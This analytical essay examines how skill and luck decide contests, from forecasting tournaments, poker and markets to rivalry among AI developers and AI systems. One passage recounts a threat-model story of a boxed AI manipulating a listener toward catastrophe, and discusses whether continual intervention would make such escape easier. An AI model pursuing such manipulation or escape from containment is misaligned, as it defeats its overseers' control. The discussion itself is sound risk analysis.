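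On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning that season, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Cup has only about fifty questions, too few to show which entrant was best. The World Cup tournament had more, and MacKay still attributed winning it partly to luck. The fact that AIs took three of the top five places in the Metaculus Cup is therefore more informative than which entrant came first.

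These results do not settle the dispute, because a system that has stopped at a ceiling and one that is still improving would look the same when they reach the human level. Their later scores should distinguish them. Alexander estimates that AI forecasters gain 0.9 points a month on his scale and had reached about 31 by July 2026. If the trend held for two years, they would reach about 53, well above the professionals' 35. That would refute Reeves's ceiling but would still be below the lowest of Alexander's three published estimates.

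Some of the remaining errors look reducible. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that AI systems cannot always open web pages that people can read and sometimes misapply probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for the article thought that AIs were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

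### How six fields compare

In many kinds of work other than forecasting, a competitor can check a result before submitting it. A mathematician whose first approach fails can try another, and a correct proof stays correct whatever happens in the world. Luck in these fields comes mostly from variation in the competitors' own performance, which shrinks as they improve. In markets, elections and wars, much of the noise comes from other people and from events, and a competitor may get only one attempt.

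The size of noise doesn't determine whether it averages out. Polling errors may be modest, but they often affect many districts in the same direction, so counting more districts reduces the overall error less than one might expect. The sizes below are based on data only for markets and, indirectly, for elections. The rest are inferred from how each field works.

| Field | Main source of noise | Size | Does it average out? |
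|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Which approach a competitor happens to try first | No outside noise once a checker can verify every step; the time to find a proof may still vary a lot | Yes, over many problems or attempts |
| Software with tests | Incomplete tests, timing faults, changes in other programs | Close to zero if the tests are complete and repeatable, larger otherwise | Mostly, but rerunning a faulty test repeats its error |
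| Engineering | Variation in materials, wear, unusual loads | Usually small where engineers can build prototypes and leave a safety margin | Yes over many units, but not for a single bridge or rocket |
| Markets | News and other traders' decisions | About 88% of the variance in mutual funds' whole records, by the estimate from Fama and French's figures | Quickly over thousands of independent trades, slowly over a few large positions |
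| Elections | Late events, turnout, polling errors | Metaculus professionals' squared error on mostly geopolitical questions is about half that of a constant 50% forecast; the irreducible part is at most that large on such questions | Poorly, because elections are few and polling errors are shared |
| War | Enemy decisions, accidents, weather, the actions of individuals | Probably large, but no comparable measurement exists | Hardly at all, because wars are rare and one result changes the conditions of the next |

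## Acting under noise: control, gambles and wins that compound

Irreducible noise limits how well anyone can forecast a contest's outcome, but competitors can change how much luck affects it. They can correct an error before it grows, choose safer or riskier tactics, and decide whom to compete against.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson argued that even a superintelligence would face low ceilings on some skills because it could not predict chaotic systems for long. In pinball, they put the limit at about twelve bounces. Heninger inferred that an actor who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well.

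Critics accepted Heninger's calculation but not the skill ceiling he inferred from it. Heninger himself had noted that good players catch the ball on the flippers and aim again. His critics thought this refuted the ceiling, because a player who keeps regaining control can keep scoring without predicting far ahead. One claimed that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

Steering an object can be much easier than placing it correctly once. Suppose an object must stay within 1 cm of a target for 20 seconds, and any deviation doubles every second. Someone who can place it only once must get it within about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre of the target (1 cm divided by 2²⁰). Another ten seconds would take about a thousand times more precision.

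If someone pushes the object back once a second, measurements accurate to 5 mm are enough to keep it near the target indefinitely. Each correction leaves an error of at most 5 mm, which doubles to 1 cm just as the next correction is due. With two corrections a second, 7 mm is accurate enough. A weak push also works if it comes while the deviation is still small. Speed, accuracy and strength can therefore partly replace one another. Fusion researchers, for example, use fast control systems to hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

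### How much foresight a flexible actor needs

Critics also cited an economic model. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, asked whether a decision-maker gains more from good short-range forecasts or good long-range ones. In each period the decision-maker sets a quantity X, such as a firm's output, and the best value of X, called θ, keeps changing. The loss in each period is:

loss = ½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

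The first term penalises being badly adapted to present conditions, and the second penalises adjusting, with α setting the size of that penalty. Because the change is squared, moving 10 units at once adds a penalty of 50α, while moving 1 unit in each of ten periods adds only 5α in total. Early warning is therefore valuable, which should favour long-range forecasts.

Millner and Heyen first valued a small improvement in forecasts at each range separately. When the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future, long-range improvements were worth more. They then gave the decision-maker a fixed amount of forecasting precision to divide among all ranges. The decision-maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment was very costly. This is because every distant event eventually comes near,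 and a good short-range forecast will then correct errors in the long-range one.

In their formula for the best decision, the distant future has little effect on the current choice. With α = 3, which they consider fairly high, and a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the best new value of X puts 58 per cent of the weight on the old value, 19 per cent on expected present conditions and 11 per cent on those one period ahead. Conditions ten periods ahead get less than 0.05 per cent.

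The model covers less than the critics needed. Its decision-maker can adapt to a changing world but has no control over it. The model also assumes that decisions can be revised. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts planners who can keep adjusting with farmers, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it if the weather is bad.

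### What chaos does limit

Chaos does rule out some plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this from inside the box, because it would have to predict every link in the chain without correcting any of them. An AI that could keep watching and intervening would face a much easier task. AI Impacts acknowledges this in the case of the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they adjust the seeding daily.

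Critics raised the broader objection that if chaos is common and prevents planning, it should prevent human planning too. Yet people build dams and fly to the Moon. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, which would have to be true for a superintelligence to do little better. But the critics have not shown how many regularities remain, and examples such as pendulums and plasmas come from systems that engineers can measure and reach.

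The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggested that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may have been chosen partly for other qualities, such as charisma, which would produce the same data. It accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that the benefit falls to nearly nothing.

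Control, or correcting course during a contest, can reduce noise and therefore luck's share of the outcome, if competitors still differ in skill. It works less well against an opponent who is also correcting course. A rival firm or army may undo each move soon after it is made, whereas a pinball table does not respond to the player's plans.

### The favourite and the underdog

Competitors can also choose how much risk to take. Mauboussin told Knowledge at Wharton that the stronger side should simplify the game and the weaker side should complicate it. His example is David, who took off his armour and fought Goliath with a sling because he would have lost a conventional fight.

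Suppose the favourite is 1 point better than the underdog, and the difference in their luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The underdog wins if it is luckier by more than 1 point, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation doubles to 2, the same gap is only half a standard deviation, and the underdog wins 31 per cent of the time.

| Skill gap | Underdog wins, noise 0.5 | Underdog wins, noise 1 | Underdog wins, noise 2 |
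|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 46% | 48% |

Closely matched competitors gain little from raising or lowering the noise. When the gap is 0.1, doubling the noise from 1 to 2 raises the weaker side's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points. In this model, no amount of noise can raise that chance above 50 per cent.

A complicated tactic usually has a drawback too, such as a worse average position. It helps the underdog only if it multiplies the noise by more than it multiplies the gap. Suppose a tactic doubles the noise but widens the gap by half a point. If the gap was 1, it becomes 1.5, and the underdog's chance still rises from 16 to 23 per cent. If the gap was 0.1, it becomes 0.6, and the chance falls from 46 to 38 per cent. Nearly equal competitors should therefore mostly play the best moves they can find.

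Competitors also have to know whether they are the favourite or the underdog. Grant, Mauboussin's interviewer, objected that about 90 per cent of people think they are above average, so many underdogs will mistake themselves for favourites. Mauboussin recommends looking at how others in the same position have fared. The table suggests that this mistake matters little between near-equals, but matters more when a clear underdog agrees to a simple contest.

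The favourite can sometimes cancel an opponent's gamble by copying it. If two fund managers are competing for the higher annual return and the one behind buys a risky share, the leader can put the same proportion of their fund into it. Its price will then move both returns equally. The manager who is behind therefore has to find a risk that the leader cannot or will not take.

### Dividing the opponent's strength

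In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 29*, Mauboussin explains complexity through a game called Colonel Blotto. Two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the war. Adding battlefields helps the side with fewer soldiers.

Suppose the favourite has 150 soldiers and the underdog 100. With three battlefields, the favourite can send 50 to each and cannot lose, because the underdog would need 51 on two of them, or 102 in all. With five battlefields, an even split puts 30 on each. The underdog can send 31 to each of three battlefields, using 93 soldiers, and abandon the other two. The favourite can no longer rely on an even split, so each side has to guess what the other will do.

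Adding battlefields helps the underdog because soldiers are a fixed supply. The favourite is spread thinner, while the underdog can give up on some battlefields. The rule that a longer contest favours the better competitor applies to contests like tennis, where the better player can use all of their skill again in every set.

Jim Rutt, a businessman and the host of the show, says he complicates the middle of a chess game when he finds his opponent is better. He also thinks that Robert E. Lee took great risks in the American Civil War because the South was weaker, and that Ulysses Grant won by avoiding such risks. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one war whether Lee's gambles improved his chances, because a sensible gamble that fails looks much like a mistake afterwards.

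### Choosing weaker opponents

As a young man, Rutt worked hard at poker, learning the odds and studying other players for clues about their cards. In a 2013 paper excerpted by Hedge Fund Alpha, Mauboussin reports that an uncle advised Rutt to spend his time "finding weak games" instead of getting better. Rutt's winnings depended on the difference in skill between him and the others at the table, and it was easier to find weaker opponents than to keep improving.

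Mauboussin gives another example from the professional poker player Annie Duke, who sometimes moved to a lower-stakes table because she could earn more per hour there. Suppose a player wins an average of 2 big blinds per 100 hands when the big blind is $10, and 8 when it is $5. The player averages $20 per 100 hands at the higher-stakes table and $40 at the lower-stakes one. Less money is also at risk in each hand there, so luck has less influence on the result.

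In investing, Mauboussin recommends looking for trades in which professionals face individuals or the seller badly needs cash. But good opportunities attract other skilled players. Rutt once picked out the weakest table in a Las Vegas poker room and found a long wait for a seat. Some contests offer no choice of opponents, so a tennis player cannot win Wimbledon by avoiding the best players.

### Many entrants and one prize

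In a large field with a single prize, luck can decide the winner even when it barely affects the scores. The economist Robert Frank simulated such contests for his book *Success and Luck* (2016), with each entrant's score based 98 per cent on skill and 2 per cent on luck. The most skilled entrant won only 22 per cent of contests with 1,000 entrants and 6 per cent of those with 100,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth*.

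To see why, suppose that skill and luck are both spread evenly from 0 to 100. Luck then accounts for only about 0.04 per cent of the variance in scores, and the better of two randomly chosen entrants wins more than 99 per cent of the time. But luck can add up to 2 points to a score, so anyone within about 2 points of the most skilled entrant could win. Among 1,000 entrants, about 20 are that close. Among 100,000, about 2,000 are. If K is the expected number of such rivals, and it is large, then:

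chance that the most skilled entrant wins ≈ √(π/2K)

This gives the most skilled entrant a 28 per cent chance of winning among 1,000 entrants and a 3 per cent chance among 100,000. Frank's figures differ, presumably because he assumed a different spread of skill. As with larger talent pools, the result depends heavily on the shape of the skill distribution. If the number of people falls exponentially as skill rises towards the top, the most skilled entrant's chance hardly falls as the field grows.

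The winner in such a contest is still very skilled. Significance, a statistics magazine, ran a similar simulation in which 100,000 doctoral students competed for 450 professorships, with luck weighted at 5 per cent. The winners' average merit score was 92 out of 100, compared with 75 for all students. Their average luck score was 69, compared with an expected 50.

*Frank, Success and Luck*, a review, reports Frank's argument that technology lets the best performers reach larger markets, and that the resulting prizes attract more contestants, which makes luck matter more. The review likens this to the paradox of skill, but the mechanism is different. In Frank's simulation, the spread of skill stays the same, and luck matters more because more people are near the top.

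Near-equals gain little from gambling against a single opponent, but they can gain a lot in a large field where only first place counts. If 100 equally skilled competitors all have a noise of 1, each wins 1 per cent of the time. If one of them doubles its noise to 2, its chance of winning rises to about 11 per cent, because finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

### When early luck grows

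In many fields, winning one contest also changes the next. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in an experiment called Music Lab, which Mauboussin describes on The Jim Rutt Show. Thousands of participants listened to nearly 50 songs by unknown bands, rated them and could download the ones they liked. A fifth of them chose without knowing the others' choices, and the researchers used their choices as a measure of quality. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", and each participant could see which songs were popular in their own world.

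All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, yet different songs became hits. One song that ranked in the middle among the independent listeners came first in one world and in the bottom tenth in another. Quality still had some influence, but Mauboussin says almost anything could happen to songs in the top third. Small early differences grew because people were drawn to songs that others had already chosen. Luck therefore did not average out over thousands of choices, as it would have if people had chosen independently.

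Mauboussin illustrates the process with an urn that holds five black marbles, four green and three red. Someone draws a marble at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. The starting numbers represent skill. If they stayed fixed, black would almost certainly be drawn most often over many draws. With the added marbles, black ends up the most common colour in only about 55 per cent of runs, green in 31 per cent and red in 14 per cent.

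The earliest draws matter most. If the first marble is black, black's share of the urn rises from 42 to 46 per cent. Once the urn holds 1,000 marbles, one more can change a share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle, and the colour with the best start usually keeps its lead.

### When later rounds correct a lucky win

Whether a lucky win lasts depends on what the winner carries into the next round. Suppose the underdog from before, with a skill gap of 1 and noise of 2, has won the first contest by luck.

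| Effect of the first win on the second contest | Chance that the underdog wins again |
|---|---|
| Winner starts 1 point behind | 16% |
| Nothing carries over | 31% |
| Winner starts 1 point ahead | 50% |
| Winner starts 2 points ahead | 69% |

If nothing carries over between rounds, later rounds tend to correct a lucky result, because the favourite is still better and the earlier luck gives the winner no advantage. A sports league that resets its points each season works this way. Some leagues go further by giving winners harder fixtures, which makes a lucky win more difficult to repeat. Investors have the same effect when they put money into a successful fund until it becomes too large to keep beating the market.

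A lucky win starts to lock in when the head start it brings is larger than the skill gap. That takes more than 1 point if the gap is 1, but anything above 0.1 is enough if the gap is 0.1. Near-equals are therefore the most exposed to lock-in, so the rewards for an early lead also matter in a close race between AI developers. If the head start fades, later rounds can correct the result. Suppose the skill gap is 1 and the underdog enters the second round with a 2-point head start, wins nothing further, and loses half of what remains after each round. In the third round, the remaining point only cancels the skill gap, and in the fourth, with half a point left, the favourite is ahead again.

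Lock-in is strongest when the losers never get another chance. A Cato Institute review of Frank's book describes a piano competition won by Vadym Kholodenko of Ukraine. The prizes launched the careers of the top three, while the other 27 competitors went home without a prize. The reviewer thinks any of those 27 could have won one if one or two jurors had felt slightly differently. Comparing the pianists' later careers can't settle this, because any difference would partly reflect the engagements and publicity that only the winners received.

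Such a prize turns a long series into a single contest. With a skill gap of 1 and a noise of 2, the better competitor has a 69 per cent chance of winning one round and a 93 per cent chance of coming out ahead over nine independent rounds. If the winner of the first round takes everything, the better competitor's chance stays at 69 per cent, however many rounds were planned.

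## Near-peer AI rivals: which conditions would hold

Luck would mostly decide contests between AI systems if four conditions held. The skill gap between the systems would have to be small compared with the noise in a single contest. The noise would have to persist as the systems improved, like the shuffle in poker. The rivals would have to compete in too few independent contests for luck to average out. And a large prize would have to depend on one contest.

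The gap, the noise and the number of contests combine into one figure:

lead ratio = gap in skill × √(effective number of contests) / noise in one contest

The better system's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the skill gap to the noise, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides' luck. At a ratio of 1, the better system wins 84 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it wins 54 per cent of the time, and the rivals would need 100 independent contests to raise the ratio to 1. A large enough gap settles even a single contest, so few trials and a big prize do not make luck decisive by themselves.

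### How often the lead changes

Nobody has measured the gap between AI developers on a scale that shows how likely one is to beat another. The nearest substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than fifty benchmark tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

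The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The count runs to about the end of June 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in early July. It can include a developer's model overtaking another from the same developer. Globaia, whose dashboard uses the same index, counts only 12 changes between developers since GPT-4.

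Some of the changes may also be due to luck in the measurement. Epoch AI published scores of 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each with an uncertainty range more than 11 points wide. Part of that uncertainty is probably common to both models, so the gap between them is known more precisely than the ranges suggest, but 0.3 points is still far too little to say which is better.

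Frequent changes of lead show that the developers are close together, but not that they are near a skill ceiling, since evenly matched developers can keep trading the lead while they all improve. Near a ceiling, the best score should rise more slowly over time. Instead, Epoch AI finds that it has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, seven weeks at the top corresponds to about 2 points of progress.

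The gap is wider for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were three months behind the frontier on average, or about 7 index points. It later put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lags in months and points don't match closely, since at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress.

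The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and one of about seven months for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 percentage points, which is too large for the rivals to be near peers on that test.

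### Would a small budget catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They measure performance by training loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. Their main formula is:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the amount of computing used in training. The 1.7 would remain however much computing a developer used, so it acts as the irreducible noise in human text. Only the second term, the excess loss, can shrink, and using ten times as much computing cuts it by just about 30 per cent.

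The table uses the formula to compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective.

| Years since the budgets were equal | Excess loss, fixed budget | Excess loss, growing budget | Gap |
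|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then narrows because both developers approach the same limit, even though the richer developer is spending over 300,000 times as much by the tenth year. With an older estimate of how slowly loss falls with computing, the peak comes after about ten years.

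The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone gets the better algorithms. If the developer with the fixed budget benefited only from cheaper hardware, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. Real developers fall between these two cases, because they publish some methods, keep others secret and learn from one another's products.

A small gap in loss may also matter more than it appears to. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens for a gap of 0.20 and about 30, roughly a sentence, for a gap of 0.09. Two models with similar losses could therefore be easy to tell apart over a long piece of work. When the researchers modelled tasks that require several correct answers, the large developers' advantage lasted longer,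 much as a small difference in errors per step can decide a long task.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a general knowledge test, the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best model at any price. When they used model size as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

They also limit the argument to models that learn from a fixed body of human text. Models now learn from trial and error and from data that other models generate, which can teach them things that no human text contains. In competitive games, a developer that keeps adding computing power might keep pulling ahead, at least until it and its rivals approach perfect play.

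The formula predicts a closer match between two rich developers. If one has the same algorithms as the other but twice the computing power, its excess loss is always about 10 per cent lower. That edge is modest, but doubling computing power is only one of several ways to get ahead.

### What could widen the gap

AI scores on a test can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI system scored only 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September under the foundation's standard conditions. If one developer makes such a jump a few months before the others, it has a large but temporary lead on that task. The difference between these two models' scores doesn't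 measure such a lead, because they came out at different times.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. The software therefore added 37 points, more than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Astra under standard conditions. Two developers with equal models could still differ greatly in skill if only one had such software.

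AI systems that help with research could widen leads, because a developer with a better system can use it to build the next one. If a follower is four months behind and the index rises by 14 points a year, the gap is about 5 points. If AI assistance made everyone's progress five times as fast and the follower stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to about 23 points. If the follower also learned to copy the leader five times as fast, its lag would shrink to less than a month and the gap would stay at about 5 points.

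The speed of copying is therefore as important as the speed of research. A developer can make copying harder by keeping its best system for internal use, where rivals cannot study it. The leader could then also speed up before anyone else, and the follower's lag would grow in months as well as in points. The lead changes since 2024 do not rule this out, because they happened when AI systems did much less of the research.

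### When a test runs out of questions

Gundlach and colleagues warn that models' scores may converge because a benchmark has a maximum, even if the models still differ in ability. Such a benchmark is called saturated, and the ranking of the top models then depends on the few questions that some of them still miss.

The corrected June 2026 version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 research-level mathematics problems, each worth 2.3 percentage points. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, or 42 of 43. A rival that solved one fewer problem would score 95.3 per cent, which would look like a clear second place in a table.

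Suppose model A has a 97 per cent chance of solving each problem, model B has a 95 per cent chance, and their mistakes are independent.

| Number of problems | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| 400 | 91% | 3% | 6% |

On 43 problems, the worse model finishes ahead more than one time in five, but with 400 problems of the same difficulty, that falls to about one time in sixteen. If both models tend to fail on the same problems, those failures cancel out, and the comparison is more reliable than the table shows.

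A model that makes 3 mistakes per hundred problems instead of 5 has cut its errors by two fifths, which may be valuable in real work, but the test has too few problems to show the improvement. Other tests are far from saturated. The best score on MirrorCode, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, was 56 per cent in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. A saturated benchmark shows that models have reached the ceiling of that test, but it is little evidence of whether the skill itself has a ceiling.

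### What an edge of 52 per cent is worth

Suppose one AI system beats another in 52 per cent of contests, with no draws. The contests might be negotiations, advertising auctions or bids for the same customers. The table shows how often the better system wins more than half of them. The last two columns assume that the results of any two contests are slightly correlated.

| Contests | Independent | Correlation of 0.001 | Correlation of 0.01 |
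|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 101 | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 81% | 65% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 65% |

The better system is very likely to be ahead after a thousand contests if the results are independent. But if results have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, the formula for the effective number of trials makes 1,001 contests equivalent to only 91 independent ones. No number of contests can be equivalent to more than 100, so another nine thousand add almost nothing.

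Even a correlation of 0.01 between contests can add a lot of variance to the total when there are many contests, though knowing one result would barely help anyone predict another. For example, 1,001 contests form about half a million pairs, and each pair adds a little variance. Together the pairs add ten times as much variance as the total would have if the contests were independent.

Copies of one AI system could easily produce such a correlation. If a thousand copies are negotiating on the same day and all misread a new tax rule in the same way, they lose many contests together. Human negotiators would misread it in different ways or ask one another about it. Developers can reduce the correlation by using different models, or by checking a sample of the copies' work before the rest act.

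A mistake the copies share counts as luck when it depends on something that changes between contests, such as which rule the government happens to amend that month. If the copies always misjudge a particular kind of opponent, that weakness is part of their skill, because it carries over from one contest to the next and already lowers their chance of winning.

### Two weeks of trading

A trading contest between language models has both problems, because the noise is large and all the models trade in the same market. Suppose one model's true return is 10 percentage points a year higher than another's, an enormous advantage for a professional investor. Suppose also that luck moves each model's yearly return by 30 percentage points, as it might with a few risky holdings, and that their luck is independent.

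In a two-week contest, the better model's expected lead is about 0.4 percentage points, but luck typically moves the difference by about 8 points, so the better model finishes ahead only about 52 per cent of the time. It would have to trade for about 30 years to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing ahead.

If both models hold similar investments, much of their luck cancels out when their returns are compared. With a correlation of 0.75 between their returns, the noise in the difference halves, and the time needed to tell the models apart falls to about seven years. Correlation between one contest and the next has the opposite effect and makes the comparison less clear.

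Running fifty copies of each model in the same fortnight would show how consistent each model is, and averaging their results would remove much of the variation in its own choices. It would not remove the luck of the market, because if the copies all bought technology shares and those shares fell, all fifty would lose. Replaying past markets would give many more trials, but a model may have learned from its training data what happened next.

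A one-off contest of this length can expose bad trading, but it can seldom rank two competent models. Losing half its money through high fees or reckless bets probably shows that a model lacks skill, as Llama 4's losses did in the poker event.

### Small advantages and large prizes

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages can have very large effects. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an extra 1 per cent return a year is worth a fortune to a large investor. A shipping company whose profit is a few per cent of revenue would gain a major advantage over its rivals by removing another 1 or 2 per cent of waste.

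His chess example shows how repetition adds to this. By the standard rating formula, the 2016 Komodo engine would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his best. Treating that score as the chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that Komodo would have won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

The same calculation gives a system with a 52 per cent chance per game only a 54 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Five games are enough to identify the stronger system when its lead is large compared with the noise, but near-peers need hundreds. Gwern's shipping company has hundreds of chances to benefit from its advantage because it saves fuel on every route, every day. His investor example assumes a steady extra 1 per cent, but a real investor with that much skill could wait decades before their results could be distinguished from luck.

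Large prizes for small differences also reward luck. If the winner of a single auction gets a whole market and the better system wins 52 per cent of such auctions, the worse system gets the market 48 per cent of the time. Gwern is right that small differences in performance can have large consequences, but between near-peers those differences will often come from luck. If the winner can then use the prize to stay ahead, the effect of that luck persists.

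### Mistaking skill for luck

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes fun of people who assume they have reached the top. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that he and all other top players know every important idea in chess, so none of them is truly better than the others. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman points out that those odds would require a rating of about 2330 against the master's 2400, and his is nowhere near that. After losing, Humman blames luck because he couldn't have foreseen how the game would turn out.

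The master had foreseen it. Humman mistakes his own uncertainty for irreducible noise, and the weaker player has trouble telling them apart. The same mistake could lead a developer to think that a rival was merely lucky, or people to think that no system could plan much better than they do. Ratings based on many games avoid the mistake because nobody has to understand why the stronger player wins.

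Humman also objects that skill is too complicated for a single number, since each player is stronger in some positions. The young woman replies that we could compare two players' likely moves in every position. If one player's moves are better in 90 per cent of positions, a single rating will predict the results well despite the exceptions.

The parable works because chess has almost no outside noise and its players have long records. It is no evidence that an equally large difference in ability would show in a market or an election. Yudkowsky also writes the sceptic as a fool, which makes the opposing view look weaker than it is.

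*Playing in the dark*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes nearly the opposite view of history. It compares shaping the future of AI to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 per cent of the money wagered and luck outweighs skill for roughly the first 100,000 hands. The online poker study described earlier put the figure at about 1,500 hands, but its players varied more in skill because many were weak.

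According to the post, history is harder still because humanity gets only one try, the variance is larger, and many problems are political. For example, the Chinese Communist Party and the Vatican both claim the right to appoint Catholic bishops in China. Even a superintelligence probably could not solve this, the post argues, because the two sides disagree about legitimate authority. The post also cites the Vietnam War, when the statistics of analysts advising the American government improved while the United States was losing.

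The post gives good reasons not to judge skill by one historical outcome, but these don't show that skill made little difference. A player with a 60 per cent chance of winning a single hand has a real advantage, even though nobody could tell from the result. History resembles a single hand only if nobody can correct a mistake before the end, but governments and companies often have years to change course.

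### Engineers and chief executives

The post and the parable disagree partly because they concern different kinds of work. Barak and Edelman draw this distinction in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. An engineer produces a program or a bridge design that others can judge on its merits, while a chief executive chooses a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect AI to have a much larger advantage over people in engineering than in strategy, because a strategy's long-term results depend on many unpredictable people and events.

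They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt the second firm would have an insurmountable advantage. If both firms have equally good engineers and the long-term outcome is mostly noise, a better strategist would win only slightly more often.

The Swedish data they cite leave open how much ability helps a chief executive. Medical doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average on an army test of cognitive ability, compared with 0.85 for the heads of companies with at least 250 employees. But the heads of those with 25 to 249 employees scored only 0.6, and those with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4. Larger companies presumably require decisions with wider and longer-lasting effects, so ability may help with such decisions too.

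A long-term result can also be the sum of many short-term ones. A company that designs slightly better products each month and fixes faults slightly sooner may be far ahead after ten years, even without an exceptional ten-year plan. Skill can then still decide the outcome, even though noise limits long-range planning. Barak and Edelman's human-led firm could match this advantage only if its AI engineers were as good as its rival's and its human managers did not slow them down.

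Gwern notes that by 2018 human partners no longer added anything to chess programs. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman proposes teaming up with the master, who declines partly because Humman is unlikely to have any good advice for him. The young woman later adds that explaining a question to Humman would take the master longer than answering it himself. Human managers could also stop being useful to AIs. They might remain useful for longer than chess partners did, though, because people can supply a company with trust, legal authority and knowledge of what the owners want.

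### AI against AI, and AI against people

The best AI systems can be close to one another in skill even if people are far behind them. Suppose two AI systems are 1 point apart in skill and the weaker one is 20 points better than a person. The table shows how often the stronger side wins a single contest.

| Noise in one contest | Stronger AI against weaker AI | Weaker AI against a person |
|---|---|---|
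| 1 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 54% | 98% |
| 100 | 50% | 58% |

When the noise is 10, luck nearly decides the contest between the two AI systems, but the person has almost no chance against either. Tennis is similar. Djokovic can lose to his closest rival but hardly ever loses to the 200th best player. A company that sees different AI systems win at different times should not conclude that its human staff could also win.

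The bottom row is closer to what Barak and Edelman expect of long-term strategy. Even a large skill advantage there raises the chance of winning only from 50 to 58 per cent. The advantage would also be smaller in a field with a low skill ceiling, since people might already be near it. But if the AI could enter a hundred such contests with independent results, it would come out ahead about 98 per cent of the time.

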